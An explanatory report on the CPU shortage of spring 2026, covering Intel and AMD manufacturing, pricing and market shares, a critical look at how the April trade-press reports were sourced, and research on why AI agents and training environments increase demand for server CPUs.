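# The CPU shortage of April 2026 and the price rises at Intel and AMD

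## Background: who makes processors, where they are made and how they are sold

In the spring of 2026, computer makers ran short of central processing units (CPUs), the chips that run a computer's programs. Intel and AMD, the two American companies that design most of them, raised their prices. In April the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported, citing industry sources, that PC processors had become harder to get than memory chips (*CPU shortage more acute than memory; industry awaits Intel 18A yield improvement*). The same week, TrendForce relayed figures that put the price rise since March at 5–10% for consumer processors and 10–20% for server processors (*Server CPU Prices Up as Much as 20% Since March*, 2026).

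### What a CPU does

A CPU, or processor, runs a program's instructions on its cores, each of which can run a separate stream of instructions. It can handle many kinds of work, including decisions, files, network traffic and the operating system. An accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), is much less flexible but can do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which is most of the work in an AI model. It cannot run a computer alone, so in an AI server a CPU starts the jobs, prepares the data and sends the heavy arithmetic to the accelerators. Intel argued at the Computex trade fair in June 2026 that agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by running programs and using tools, gives the CPU more of this coordinating work, according to DataCenterNews' *Intel unveils Xeon 6+ & widens AI push at Computex* (2026).

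Many servers have no accelerator. Brady Wang of the market research firm Counterpoint, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *CPU Shortage Looms! Intel and AMD Prices to Rise 10%-15% Starting March* (2026), said that AI data centres also need ordinary servers and storage servers, and that all of these run on CPUs.

Client CPUs go into laptops, desktops and similar machines, and server CPUs go into data centres. The two kinds share much of their design but differ greatly in size. AMD's largest mainstream desktop chips have 16 cores, while Intel's newest server processor, the Xeon 6+, has up to 288, though these are a small, power-saving type. According to HotHardware's *Intel 18A Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest CPUs Debut* (2026), the cores are on up to twelve separate pieces of silicon, with 24 cores each, which sit on three larger pieces that hold shared memory. A PC maker typically pays between a few tens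 and a few hundred dollars for a client CPU, while the biggest server CPUs have list prices above $10,000. PC brands such as HP, Dell and Lenovo buy most client chips. Server chips go to server manufacturers and, directly or through them, to the large cloud companies.

### From wafer to finished chip

Chip-making begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory (a "fab") builds many chips at once, layer by layer. The industry measures factory capacity in wafers per month. A process node is a generation of chip-making technology, such as Intel 7, Intel 18A or TSMC's N3. The numbers in these names no longer measure any part of the chip, and they aren't comparable between companies. A newer node generally fits more transistors into the same area and does more computation per watt. Engineers design a chip for a particular node, and moving it to another means redoing much of the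 design, so spare capacity on one node does little to relieve a shortage on another.

Some chips on every wafer fail. The share that work is called the yield, and it falls as chips get larger. If defects occur at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a chip of area *A* has none with probability e^(−*AD*). At an illustrative defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre, about 90% of chips measuring one square centimetre will work, but only 55% of chips measuring six. Partly for this reason, Intel and AMD now assemble large processors from several small pieces, called tiles or chiplets, so a defect ruins one tile instead of the whole processor.

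Packaging follows the wafer stage. It involves cutting the wafer apart, joining the tiles that belong together, mounting them on a substrate and testing the result. The substrate is a layered board inside the package that connects the silicon to the rest of the machine. Processors made of many tiles often need more advanced substrates, and Intel's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the American securities regulator, described the supply as constrained. AMD's *Form 10-K* for the same year listed substrates among the components that only a limited number of suppliers make.

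The output of finished processors is roughly the number of wafers times the chips per wafer times the yield, provided there are enough substrates and packaging lines. Better yields produce more chips from the same number of wafers. Making more wafers usually requires more factory capacity, which is slow to add. A chipmaker has to put up the building and its clean rooms, then order, install and tune the production tools. For the most advanced nodes, these include extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The node itself must first be developed, which takes years. Intel develops each node in Oregon and generally transfers it to its other fabs once it works at high volume. Intel says it has to invest years before it sees any return. Converting an existing line is quicker, but when Intel switched part of its client production to server chips in late 2025,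 the change still took several months and left a temporary gap in output, according to heise online's *Processors*.

### Two companies, two ways of manufacturing

Intel designs its processors and makes most of them in its own fabs, which in 2025 were mainly in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel. It also buys some tiles and some whole products from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). It does so partly because at times it had no comparable process of its own ready. TSMC is also Intel's main competitor in manufacturing.

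AMD has no chip fabrication plants. TSMC makes all AMD processors that use nodes of 7 nanometres or below, and GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, makes some that use older nodes. Two joint ventures between AMD and the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics do most of the packaging. AMD warns its investors that some of these manufacturers have no obligation to supply it beyond the orders already placed, and that they could put other customers first.

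The table matches the main products to the process behind their computing cores.

| Product | What it is | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Raptor Lake | Intel PC chips, 13th- and 14th-generation Core | Intel 7 |
| Arrow Lake | Intel PC chips, in the Core Ultra Series 2 family | TSMC or Intel 3, depending on the version |
| Panther Lake | Intel laptop chips, Core Ultra Series 3 | Intel 18A |
| Core Series 3 | Intel chips for cheaper laptops | Intel 18A |
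| Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon | Intel server chips from 2023 | Intel 7 |
| Xeon 6 | Intel server chips from 2024 | Intel 3, with input/output tiles on Intel 7 |
| Xeon 6+ | Intel server chips from June 2026 | Intel 18A, with base tiles on Intel 3 |
| Current Ryzen | AMD PC chips | TSMC, 7 nm or smaller |
| Current (fifth-generation) EPYC | AMD server chips | TSMC, 7 nm or smaller |

Most of the Intel entries come from its annual report, which lists the manufacturer of part of the Core Ultra Series 2 family only as "an external foundry". HWCooling's *Intel and AMD to increase CPU prices by 10–15 %* names TSMC as the maker of most Core Ultra chips. The 18A entries come from Intel's launch material. At the CES trade show in January, Intel (2026) presented Core Ultra Series 3 as the first computing platform on 18A. In April, Intel (2026) confirmed that Core Series 3, the cheaper line without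 "Ultra" in its name, uses the same node. Intel's *Postcard from Computex 2026* (2026) gives that line's former code name, Wildcat Lake. Intel (2025) had already introduced Xeon 6+, code-named Clearwater Forest, as its first server processor on 18A, and Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) dates the launch to 1 June.

In May AMD (2026) announced that production of its next server processors, the sixth-generation EPYC line code-named Venice, was ramping up on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The largest version, with 256 cores, was due in the last quarter of 2026 and the full range only in 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*.

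Raptor Lake, an old PC chip, and the widely used fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips are all made on the Intel 7 process, so they compete for the same wafers. Intel 7 accounted for the majority of Intel's in-house processor production by revenue in 2025. Much of what Intel sold was therefore made on a process older than 3-nanometre. TrendForce repeated a claim from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that the mainstream CPU generations of Intel and AMD all use a 3-nanometre process, but this is true of only parts of the range.

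### Orders, contracts and three kinds of price

Only a minority of processors are sold separately in shops. Intel and AMD sell processors to original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), which sell computers under their own brands; to original design manufacturers (ODMs), which design and build machines for OEMs and cloud companies; and directly to the largest cloud companies. Distributors supply other buyers, including thousands of small firms that assemble PCs.

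Chipmakers and their customers make only loose commitments to each other. Intel's customers generally buy by individual purchase order, which they can typically cancel, change or delay with little or no notice and no penalty. AMD works from its customers' forecasts, usually without a minimum purchase, and generally lets them cancel standard products up to 30 days before shipment without significant fees. A buyer who fears a shortage can therefore order more than it needs and cancel later, so a large backlog of orders is only weak evidence of demand. When supply falls short, the chipmaker decides how much each customer gets, which the trade calls allocation. The other common sign of scarcity is a long lead time, the wait between order and delivery. An executive at a server manufacturer told the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia that the normal lead time is one to two weeks, according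 to Wallstreetcn.

Processors have three kinds of price. The list price is the one Intel and AMD publish as a recommendation or a starting point. The contract price is what a large buyer negotiates, which differs for each customer and is usually well below the list price. The retail price is what a shop charges for a boxed processor, and it changes with stock and competition. These prices can move separately, and HWCooling described two ways this might happen in 2026. Intel could charge distributors more without changing the list price, so shop prices would rise and the list price would no longer be much of a guide to them. Or the chipmakers could reduce the discounts they give big PC makers, whose costs would then rise faster than those of someone buying a single chip, since Intel and AMD compete fiercely for retail customers.

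Customers may pay less than the contract price, because both companies pay rebates. AMD also compensates distributors for unsold stock when it lowers its prices. AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), an amended annual report, states that the company estimates all such adjustments before it books revenue. A chipmaker can thus raise what a customer pays by cutting a rebate, without changing any published price.

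Another measure, taken from company accounts, is the average selling price (ASP), which is revenue divided by units sold. It changes when prices change or when customers buy a different mix of chips. AMD's client revenue grew by 51% in 2025, to $10.6 billion, because the company sold 15% more processors at a 31% higher average price (1.15 × 1.31 ≈ 1.51). Some of that 31% may reflect a shift towards more expensive models, so the price of any given Ryzen did not necessarily rise by that much. AMD swapped the two percentages in its original report and filed the amendment to correct them.

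### Market shares before the shortage

Intel and AMD make processors that use x86, the instruction set most PC and server software is written for. Their main rivals use designs based on Arm, a different instruction set, as Apple does in its Macs. In 2025 more than 85% of the processors in PCs and roughly 78% of those in servers were x86 chips, according to Nikkei Asia figures that Wallstreetcn relayed.

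The bank UBS estimated that Intel's share of the server market fell from over 90% in 2019 to about 60% in 2025, while AMD's rose from around 5% to more than 20%, according to RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*, a Reuters story from February 2026. Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments, puts AMD at 28.8% of server units in the last quarter of 2025, but it counts only x86 chips. If x86 made up 78% of all servers, AMD's share of the whole would be about 22%, which is close to the UBS estimate.

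heise online published Mercury's unit shares together with AMD's own estimates of its revenue shares. From the two one can work out how AMD's average price compared with Intel's, as the last column does.

| x86 segment | AMD units, Q3 2025 | AMD units, Q4 2025 | AMD revenue, Q4 2025 | AMD's average price relative to Intel's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 27.8% | 28.8% | 41.3% | about 1.7 times |
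| Desktop | 33.6% | 36.4% | 42.6% | about 1.3 times |
| Notebook | 21.9% | 26.0% | 24.9% | about 0.94 times |

AMD's unit share of all x86 processors in the fourth quarter was 31.3%, including those in game consoles and embedded devices. Tom's Hardware, also using Mercury's data, gives 29.2%, probably because that figure excludes them.

The third-quarter column is the better guide to the market before the shortage. AMD gained four points of notebook share in the following three months, partly because Intel shifted production from client chips to server chips, which reduced its supply of notebook chips the most. AMD had made little progress in industrial computers, which run factory equipment and similar machinery. DIGITIMES put Intel's share there at roughly 90%, so the manufacturers of these computers had few alternatives.

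## What the April 2026 reports said and how they were sourced

### The DIGITIMES report of 17 April

Sources told DIGITIMES for its report of 17 April 2026 that memory chips were scarce and expensive but still available to buyers with enough money, while several Intel and AMD processors were unavailable at any price. DIGITIMES did not list those processors. The only family it singled out was Raptor Lake, Intel's PC line from 2022, which it called the scarcest. One source said that lead times had become meaningless because waiting no longer guaranteed a delivery.

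Analysts expected Intel to discontinue Raptor Lake during 2026, so PC makers were moving their orders to the newer Arrow Lake and Panther Lake chips. Most would probably settle on Arrow Lake, since Panther Lake cost more. The shortage therefore looks narrower than the headline suggests, because the chip buyers missed most was a cheap older one with more modern replacements. DIGITIMES did not report how easy those replacements were to get. Makers of industrial computers were worse off because they could get memory by paying a premium, but could not get the Intel processors they depended on.

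Low-end Intel chips had been in short supply since 2025, and some manufacturers had turned to AMD. By April, according to DIGITIMES, chips from both companies were in short supply. Its sources expected gradual relief as yields of Intel's new 18A process improved. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had reportedly said that 18A production had started but yields were below expectations. He had made a similar but milder remark to investors in January, saying that yields matched the company's plans but were "still below where I want them to be", according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). On 23 April, six days after the DIGITIMES report, Tan said that 18A yields were running ahead of internal projections, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the first quarter.

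DIGITIMES also reported that both companies had recently raised prices by 10–15%. Notebook suppliers expected no further increases in the near future, because their problem was getting chips at all. Some insiders thought higher PC prices would weaken consumer demand in the second half of the year. Notebook manufacturers had shipped more than expected in the first quarter, but only because brands had brought orders forward, and they expected full-year shipments to be lower than in 2025. The article therefore gave two reasons to expect the shortage to ease, better yields and weaker demand, though its headline mentioned only the first.

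DIGITIMES named only one source, Tan, whom it cited second-hand. It described the others as industry contacts, suppliers, notebook supply chain representatives, insiders, observers and experts. It did not report how many there were, which companies they worked for, or how many chips anyone had ordered and received. The "several" unobtainable processors could therefore be a small or a large part of the market.

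### The TrendForce item of 22 April

TrendForce is a market research firm with a news desk that says it works independently of the research team. The desk published the 22 April item, which summarised an article in Commercial Times. The newspaper got its figures of 5–10% for consumer processors and 10–20% for server processors from some ODMs, the firms that build computers for the brands, so they are not TrendForce's own measurements.

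*AMD and Intel Consumer CPU Prices Jump 10% in a Month*, Mujtaba's article for the hardware site Wccftech, quotes machine-translated passages of the Commercial Times story, which also attribute the figures to ODMs. ODMs buy processors in bulk, so they should know what they pay, and the figures are probably contract prices. But neither the translated passages nor TrendForce's summary identifies the ODMs or the processor models, or makes clear whether the ranges are averages.

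Other claims in the same item are less well sourced. Unnamed supply chain sources predicted another round of increases in the third quarter. The item attributes an expected further rise of 8–10% at Intel only to "the market". Commercial Times also reported that AMD planned two price increases for server chips, of 16–17% in total, and cited institutional investors for the forecast that processors would stay scarce through 2027.

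In March, TrendForce's researchers published their own finding that Intel had raised the prices of some entry-level and older notebook processors by more than 15%. TrendForce's news desk reported this in *Intel Reportedly Says CPU Supply Tightness Is Affecting All Customers* (2026), alongside material from Reuters and the trade publication CRN. Readers can easily confuse TrendForce's own figures with those from other outlets because both appear on the same website.

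The ODMs' numbers also changed slightly as other outlets repeated them. Commercial Times reported them as increases since March, which by 22 April could mean up to seven weeks. Mujtaba's headline shortened this to one month. Kundu, in *CPU prices jump 20% since March*, credited the figures to "reports" and placed the consumer increase "over the past month". These articles all rely on the same newspaper story, so none of them independently confirms the figures.

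### The warnings from January to March

Intel had warned of tight supply months before the two April articles. In October 2025 it told investors that supply would be tightest in the first quarter of 2026. On 22 January its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, explained that Intel had used up the buffer stock that met part of the demand in late 2025. Intel had switched some production to server chips, but the extra chips would not leave the factory until late in the first quarter. Zinsner put finished stock at about 40% of its peak and described shipments as "hand-to-mouth", according to Converge Digest.

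Intel's accounts, published the same day, fit this description. Finished goods were worth $2.8 billion at the end of December, 19% less than a year earlier, while the value of unfinished chips had risen by about 5%. Zinsner conceded that Intel had not planned for so many more server processors. Its largest cloud customers had indicated they would want chips with more cores, but not more chips, as CRN Asia's *Intel expects CPU shortage to peak before April* reported.

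On 6 February Reuters reported that Intel and AMD had warned customers in China about shortages of server processors. In the version RTÉ carried, two unnamed people said Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips, with waits of up to six months. One of them and a third source, a distributor, said AMD had also warned customers. Only the distributor gave a wait time for AMD, which was eight to ten weeks for some products. Intel replied that its inventory would be lowest in the first quarter and that supply would then improve. AMD said it was confident of meeting demand.

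In the first half of March, CRN, which covers companies that resell computers, attributed some of the complaints to named people. In CRN's *Intel Global Channel Chief On CPU Shortage*, Dave Guzzi, who manages Intel's relations with resellers, said that partners were getting less than they wanted "across the board". Mike Turicchi of NCS Technologies, a Virginia firm that builds rugged servers, reported waits of up to six months for entry-level and midrange Xeon chips. Vendors had told NCS that new orders of Intel-based Chromebooks, cheap laptops that run Google's software, could take a year. But Greg King of the distributor D&H said he saw Intel supply problems only in Chromebooks.

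Nikkei Asia's report in late March was the most influential of these, and much of what later articles said about lead times comes from it. Yang's *Intel confirms CPU price rises amid supply constraints, raising global hardware costs* summarizes the report as saying that HP and Dell were receiving fewer processors than they needed and that the gap had been growing since late February. The average wait had risen from one or two weeks to eight to twelve weeks. Tom's Hardware's *PC makers face shortages of Intel and AMD CPUs* shows that this average came from a single executive at a server manufacturer, and that another executive said waits could reach six months. TrendForce's item of 22 April credited the average to "sources" in the plural.

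An executive at a gaming PC company told Nikkei that "even if we pay more we still cannot get more", and called the shortage "no less than the memory chip situation". Three weeks later, the DIGITIMES sources called the CPU shortage worse than the memory shortage. Nikkei also had a named source, Jose Liao, who runs the systems business at Asus. He said that the gap was widening and that midrange chips would be hardest to get, according to PC Gamer's *CPU shortage is 'getting more serious day by day'*.

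| Reported | Product | Wait | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | Processors in general | 1–2 weeks | Server-maker executive, to Nikkei |
| 6 February | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, China | Up to 6 months | Two unnamed people, to Reuters |
| 6 February | Some AMD server chips, China | 8–10 weeks | One distributor, to Reuters |
| Early March | Entry-level and midrange Xeon, US | Up to 6 months | Mike Turicchi, to CRN |
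| Early March | Intel-based Chromebooks, US | Possibly a year | Vendors, according to Turicchi |
| Late March | Some Lenovo data-centre products | More than 6 months | Vlad Rozanovich of Lenovo, to CRN |
| Late March | Processors in general | 8–12 weeks on average, up to 6 months | Two executives, to Nikkei |
| 17 April | Scarce PC chips, chiefly Raptor Lake | No meaningful estimate | One unnamed source, to DIGITIMES |

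These figures cover different products and countries, so they do not form a single trend. The six-month waits for Xeon chips, for example, already existed in February. Some figures also changed when they were repeated. Rozanovich said Lenovo had told some customers it could not ship certain products within six months, but Yang's summary turned this minimum wait into a maximum by giving a delivery time of up to six months.

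A long lead time also does not measure how many chips are missing. The wait roughly equals outstanding orders divided by weekly deliveries. If a chipmaker delivers 100,000 processors a week and has orders for 200,000, a new customer waits two weeks. The wait reaches ten weeks if orders grow to a million or deliveries drop to 20,000 a week. Intel's first-quarter revenue was almost the same as the previous quarter's, so its total deliveries are very unlikely to have fallen that far, though deliveries of a single line such as Raptor Lake may have. Most of the increase in the average wait therefore probably came from growing orders, some of which were placed early. The distributor in the Reuters story said that Chinese customers had hurried to buy processors when memory prices began to rise.

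### What the companies confirmed

Intel confirmed the shortage through Zinsner in January, Guzzi in March and Tan on 23 April, when Tan told investors that demand was running ahead of supply in all of Intel's businesses. In the same week as the Nikkei report, Intel's David Feng told CRN that the company had been raising prices for PC makers, partly because of the shortage, but he would not give details (*Intel Exec Confirms CPU Price Increases For OEMs Amid Supply Crunch*). Intel also told Nikkei that it had informed customers of price changes on "select products", whereas Nikkei had reported increases across all series. *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reported that Tan was still "disappointed" in October that Intel could not meet demand.

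AMD confirmed much less. It did not answer CRN's question about price increases. In May its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that AMD was working with suppliers to "meaningfully increase" its capacity because of demand for server processors, according to Tom's Hardware. Her statement does not support the claim that AMD's PC processors had run out.

The more dramatic claims rest on unnamed people, including the comparison with memory, the chips that were unavailable at any price, the average lead time and the size of the price rises. The first two have some support from a second Nikkei report, in May, which heise online's *PC manufacturers* summarised. One PC company manager had ordered 100 processors made on the older Intel 7 process and received 30 chips, ten of which were newer 18A models instead. Another manager called the processor shortage worse than the memory shortage. Nikkei also reported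 that supply had improved for industrial PC makers, which DIGITIMES had described as especially hard hit a few weeks earlier. Some of Nikkei's sources may also have spoken to DIGITIMES, so the May report only partly confirms the first two claims.

The sources also had interests of their own. A well-publicised shortage helps PC makers and ODMs to justify higher prices, hurry customers into ordering and press Intel for a larger share of its chips. If they speak openly about a shortage, customers may go to a competitor that has chips, but anonymous sources avoid that risk. Scarcity also makes distributors' stock more valuable, so King's remark that D&H was short only of Chromebooks went against the company's interest, which gives it some weight. The institutional investors behind the forecast for 2027 may own shares in the companies that would profit.

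Intel had reasons both to publicize the shortage and to play it down. Investors much prefer to hear that a company is short of supply than short of customers. Intel's shares rose by more than 22% in after-hours trading following its 23 April results, which beat expectations and came with talk of booming CPU demand, according to Fortune (2026). But admitting a shortage also drives customers to AMD, and Intel was more reassuring with customers. Guzzi asked partners to be patient and expected only "relatively small price changes". AMD gained from appearing to be the company that could supply chips.

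### Why shops still had processors

Consumers saw little of this in April. PC Gamer's *Report claims the global CPU shortage is 'more acute for processors'*, an article about the DIGITIMES report, found many gaming processors at reasonable prices in component listings. In *Intel and AMD CPU prices are increasing by up to 20%*, Willetts found that the reported increases had not yet reached shops. AMD's popular Ryzen 7 9800X3D was cheaper than ever in the UK, though close to its record high in the US. Intel had launched two low-priced desktop chips in the week of the Nikkei report, which PC Gamer thought slightly odd.

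Both accounts can be true, because shops and PC makers mostly buy different chips. Shops sell boxed desktop processors, while most laptop processors are soldered in at the factory and aren't sold separately. Intel's current desktop line is also made largely at TSMC, so it competes less with server chips for space in Intel's factories. According to heise online's *Processor shortage to become acute in the coming months*, both chipmakers seemed to be favouring high-end models in retail, and entry-level and midrange chips were most at risk of running short.

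PC makers also find it harder to switch than someone building a single PC, who can quickly pick another processor and, if necessary, another motherboard. A manufacturer needs thousands of the chip it designed a machine around. Erik Stromquist, chairman of the Chromebook maker CTL, told CRN that companies that had planned their 2026 products around Intel could not easily change "on the fly" because new processors need new designs.

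Weak demand may also have helped keep the shelves full, since fewer people were likely to build a new PC with memory so expensive. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs* reported a steep fall in shipments, though this was several months after the April reports. The clearest exception in the shops was a cheap chip, AMD's old Ryzen 5 5600. It had at times sold for under €80 in Germany, and by late March it cost about 40% more.

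## Why AI data centres began to need more CPUs

Intel attributed much of the shortage to data-centre customers ordering far more server processors than it had planned for. Tan told investors in April that these customers were installing more CPUs per accelerator than before, according to Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026). He said this was "not just our wishful thinking", but he gave no figures. By then, university researchers had begun to measure what CPUs do in AI systems, and their results support part of his claim.

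### Feeding the accelerators

A language model works on tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The CPU turns the incoming text into tokens, groups requests from different users and sends the accelerators their next instructions. It has to act at least once for every token the model produces. It also fetches data from memory, disks and the network, and decodes images and video for models that accept them.

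In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI server has too few CPU cores. They ran three open models on four or eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and varied the number of cores, from one more than the number of GPUs up to eight per GPU. With the fewest cores, the first token took 1.5 to 7 times as long to arrive as it did with ample cores, and some requests timed out after 200 seconds. The GPUs computed at the same speed but sat idle between instructions. GPUs that share a model must exchange results at every step, so one late instruction delays the whole group.

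Idle GPUs cost much more than spare CPU cores. Chung and colleagues give a rental price of $55.04 an hour for a cloud server with eight H100 GPUs, and three to six cents an hour for a virtual CPU core. If the GPUs are idle a tenth of the time, the customer wastes about $5.50 an hour, enough to rent 110 virtual cores at five cents each. A data-centre owner therefore has good reason to pay more for CPUs rather than go without.

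Feeding accelerators does not by itself require more CPUs per accelerator than AI servers already have. The H100 servers in the experiment have 64 cores for eight GPUs, or eight per GPU, and Chung and colleagues saw a risk of slowdown mainly below four to eight cores per GPU. They found such low ratios mostly where several users shared a server and requested too few cores, and rarely where one job had the whole machine. A faster program for turning text into tokens allowed one configuration that had timed out to finish, though users still waited about twice as long as with ample cores. Other designs let accelerators fetch data from storage or the network without involving the CPU. The work of feeding accelerators therefore explains why CPU demand grows with the number of accelerators, but not why it would grow faster.

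### One agent request from prompt to answer

Agents add a different kind of work because they alternate between running the model and running ordinary programs, whereas a chatbot answers from the model alone. The table shows the steps in a typical request, in which a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests.

| Step | Chip | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | CPU | The server checks the request and opens a container, an isolated workspace with a copy of the program |
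| 2. Prepare the prompt | CPU | Software combines the request, the instructions and relevant files, and turns the text into tokens |
| 3. Read the prompt | Accelerator | The model processes the input tokens together |
| 4. Write a response | Accelerator, with the CPU directing each step | The model produces tokens one by one, here a command to run the tests |
| 5. Check and run the command | CPU | Software checks that the agent may run the command, then runs the tests in the container |
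| 6. Return the result | CPU, then accelerator | Software adds the test output to the conversation, and the model decides what to do next |
| 7. Repeat and finish | Both | The agent edits the code and tests it again until it passes, then sends its answer |

The division of work follows *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), in which the CPU also searches for relevant documents and checks the model's output. An agent can repeat this loop many times. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) analyses two weeks of traffic from a commercial platform with over 10,000 GPUs, where 1.42 million tasks produced 11.69 million requests to the models, or about eight per task. The median request had 70,000 input tokens and 188 output tokens.

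Requests with so much input and so little output shift work towards the CPU. The accelerator keeps its earlier results, so at each turn it processes only the few hundred new tokens, but the CPU usually converts the entire conversation into tokens again. In tests that imitated such turns, Chung and colleagues found that this conversion could account for up to about 80% of the wait for the first token, although only with long conversations and many simultaneous requests.

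### How much time and energy goes to the CPU

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurements in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*. They timed five kinds of agent on two machines. One combined a 64-core Intel Xeon 6 with an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, a GPU for workstations and smaller servers. The other was Nvidia's GH200, which joins a 72-core Grace CPU to a faster data-centre GPU. The researchers also estimated how the GH200's energy use above idle was split between its CPU and GPU.

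| Agent and the tool it uses | Tool's share of time, Xeon machine | Tool's share of time, GH200 | CPU's share of energy above idle, GH200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching 115 GB of documents | 81–83% | up to 89% | 61% |
| Chemistry, computing the shapes of large molecules | 85% | 88% | 35–60% |
| Web search, summarising the pages found | 48–55% | 40–45% | 42–57% |
| Coding, running commands and Python programs | 25–38% | up to 65% | 10–33% |
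| Mathematics, calling an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% | 11–18% |

The last row shows all the time spent outside the model. Little of that time was spent on the local CPU, because the calculator ran on third-party servers.

Several choices in the experiment raised the CPU's share. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones, so the GPU finished its part quickly. The document search compared each question with every entry in the collection, while many commercial systems use approximate methods that need much less computation. Raj and colleagues calculated the CPU's energy by subtracting the GPU's from the total for the module, so the CPU figure includes the energy used by everything else on the module. Two of the five authors work at Intel. The highest percentages come from agents that support the case for more CPUs unusually well,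 though none of this makes the measurements wrong.

*KAIROS* (2026), a paper on saving power in agent systems, treats accelerators as the main users of power even when agents use CPUs for their tools. It also cites an estimate that an agent uses 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a single question to a model. Agents can therefore greatly increase demand for both accelerators and CPUs.

An operator also cannot tell from a share of time how many processors to buy. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded the agent Claude Code carrying out 144 coding tasks on a 24-core desktop machine. The model accounted for 40–45% of the time and tools for 13–24%. The remaining 31–48% went on starting the container and the agent, which an operator might shorten by keeping containers ready. Yet each agent used on average only 8–13% of a single core. Processor use was low most of the time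 and rose in short bursts when the agent ran tests or installed software. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in over 100 containers on a commercial platform.

The machine Zheng and colleagues used would run out of memory long before it ran out of processing power. Its 128 GB would hold 32 to 64 agents if all of them reached their peak needs at once, and those agents would use less than 36% of the processor. This somewhat weakens the case that agents require more CPUs, but an operator who needs more memory often has to buy another server, which contains at least one CPU.

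Coding agents' need for CPUs depends mainly on how many run at the same time, because extra cores barely speed up a single agent. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding tasks on an Intel desktop processor and excluded the model's time from the results. Going from one core to four made the median task at most 5% faster. When they ran eight agents at once, each with its own core, the median task took 16–20% longer than for one agent alone, so eight cores completed between six and seven times as much work as one. Extra cores can speed up searching much more. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test by Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, where a question-answering agent responded 13 times faster with eight cores than with two.

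### Environments for training

Developers also run thousands of agents while training a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times in a simulated environment, a program scores each attempt, and the training process makes successful behaviour more likely. The environment may be a coding project, a website or an office program. Accelerators run and adjust the model, while CPUs run the environments and often score the attempts. In April, Tan named reinforcement learning as one of the workloads behind the new demand.

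The number of CPUs needed depends heavily on how much spare capacity the developer wants. Suppose one round of training uses 1,000 coding tasks and the model attempts each 16 times, with all 16,000 attempts running at once in separate containers. The experiments in *Beyond Energy* (2026) gave each agent container 1.5 logical cores and 12 GB of memory. Most server processors present each physical core as two logical ones, so the 16,000 containers would need 12,000 physical cores, or about 94 processors with 128 cores each, and 192 terabytes of memory. If the developer planned for the highest average use that Zheng and colleagues measured, 13.2% of a core per container, 17 processors would be enough, but the agents would have to wait whenever their bursts of activity coincided.

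### The ratio of CPUs to accelerators

The industry often summarises this as a ratio of CPUs to accelerators. The H100 servers that Chung and colleagues used have two CPUs for eight GPUs, or one for every four, while the GH200 has one CPU for each GPU. A cluster with *N* accelerators and *k* accelerators per CPU needs *N*/*k* CPUs.

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 25,000 CPUs at a ratio of one CPU to four accelerators, 50,000 at one to two, and 100,000 at one to one. Moving from the first ratio to the last adds 75,000 CPUs without adding any accelerators. Operators can put the additional CPUs in servers separate from the accelerators that only run tools and environments. In October, Intel reported significant demand for 2027 for racks of this kind, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings*, a market research platform's summary of Intel's earnings call.

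The effect on the whole market depends on the share of server CPUs that AI clusters already use. If they took 10% of all server CPUs at a ratio of one CPU to four accelerators, a move to one to one would raise total demand by 30%, and a move to one to two would raise it by 10%. Either change would lift demand once, perhaps over several years. After that, CPU demand from AI would grow only as fast as the number of accelerators, unless the ratio kept changing.

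Faster accelerators can increase the CPU capacity needed per accelerator even if agents stay the same. Take a coding task that needs 60 seconds of work from an accelerator and 40 seconds from a CPU. An accelerator that is three times as fast can handle three times as many such tasks in an hour, so it needs three times as much CPU capacity to run their tools. Consistent with this, the coding agent's tools in the tests by Raj and colleagues took up to 38% of the time on the machine with the slower GPU and up to 65% on the one with the faster GPU.

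Chip counts can mislead because processors vary so much in size. The GH200 has four times as many CPUs per GPU as the H100 servers, but nine times as many CPU cores per GPU (72 compared with eight). Operators can also add cores without adding chips by buying larger processors, as Intel's cloud customers had originally indicated they would. The ratio of CPUs to GPUs then fell with the GH200's successor, Nvidia's GB200, which has one Grace CPU for every two GPUs. Because Nvidia designs the Arm-based Grace itself, a higher ratio does not necessarily bring Intel or AMD more orders.

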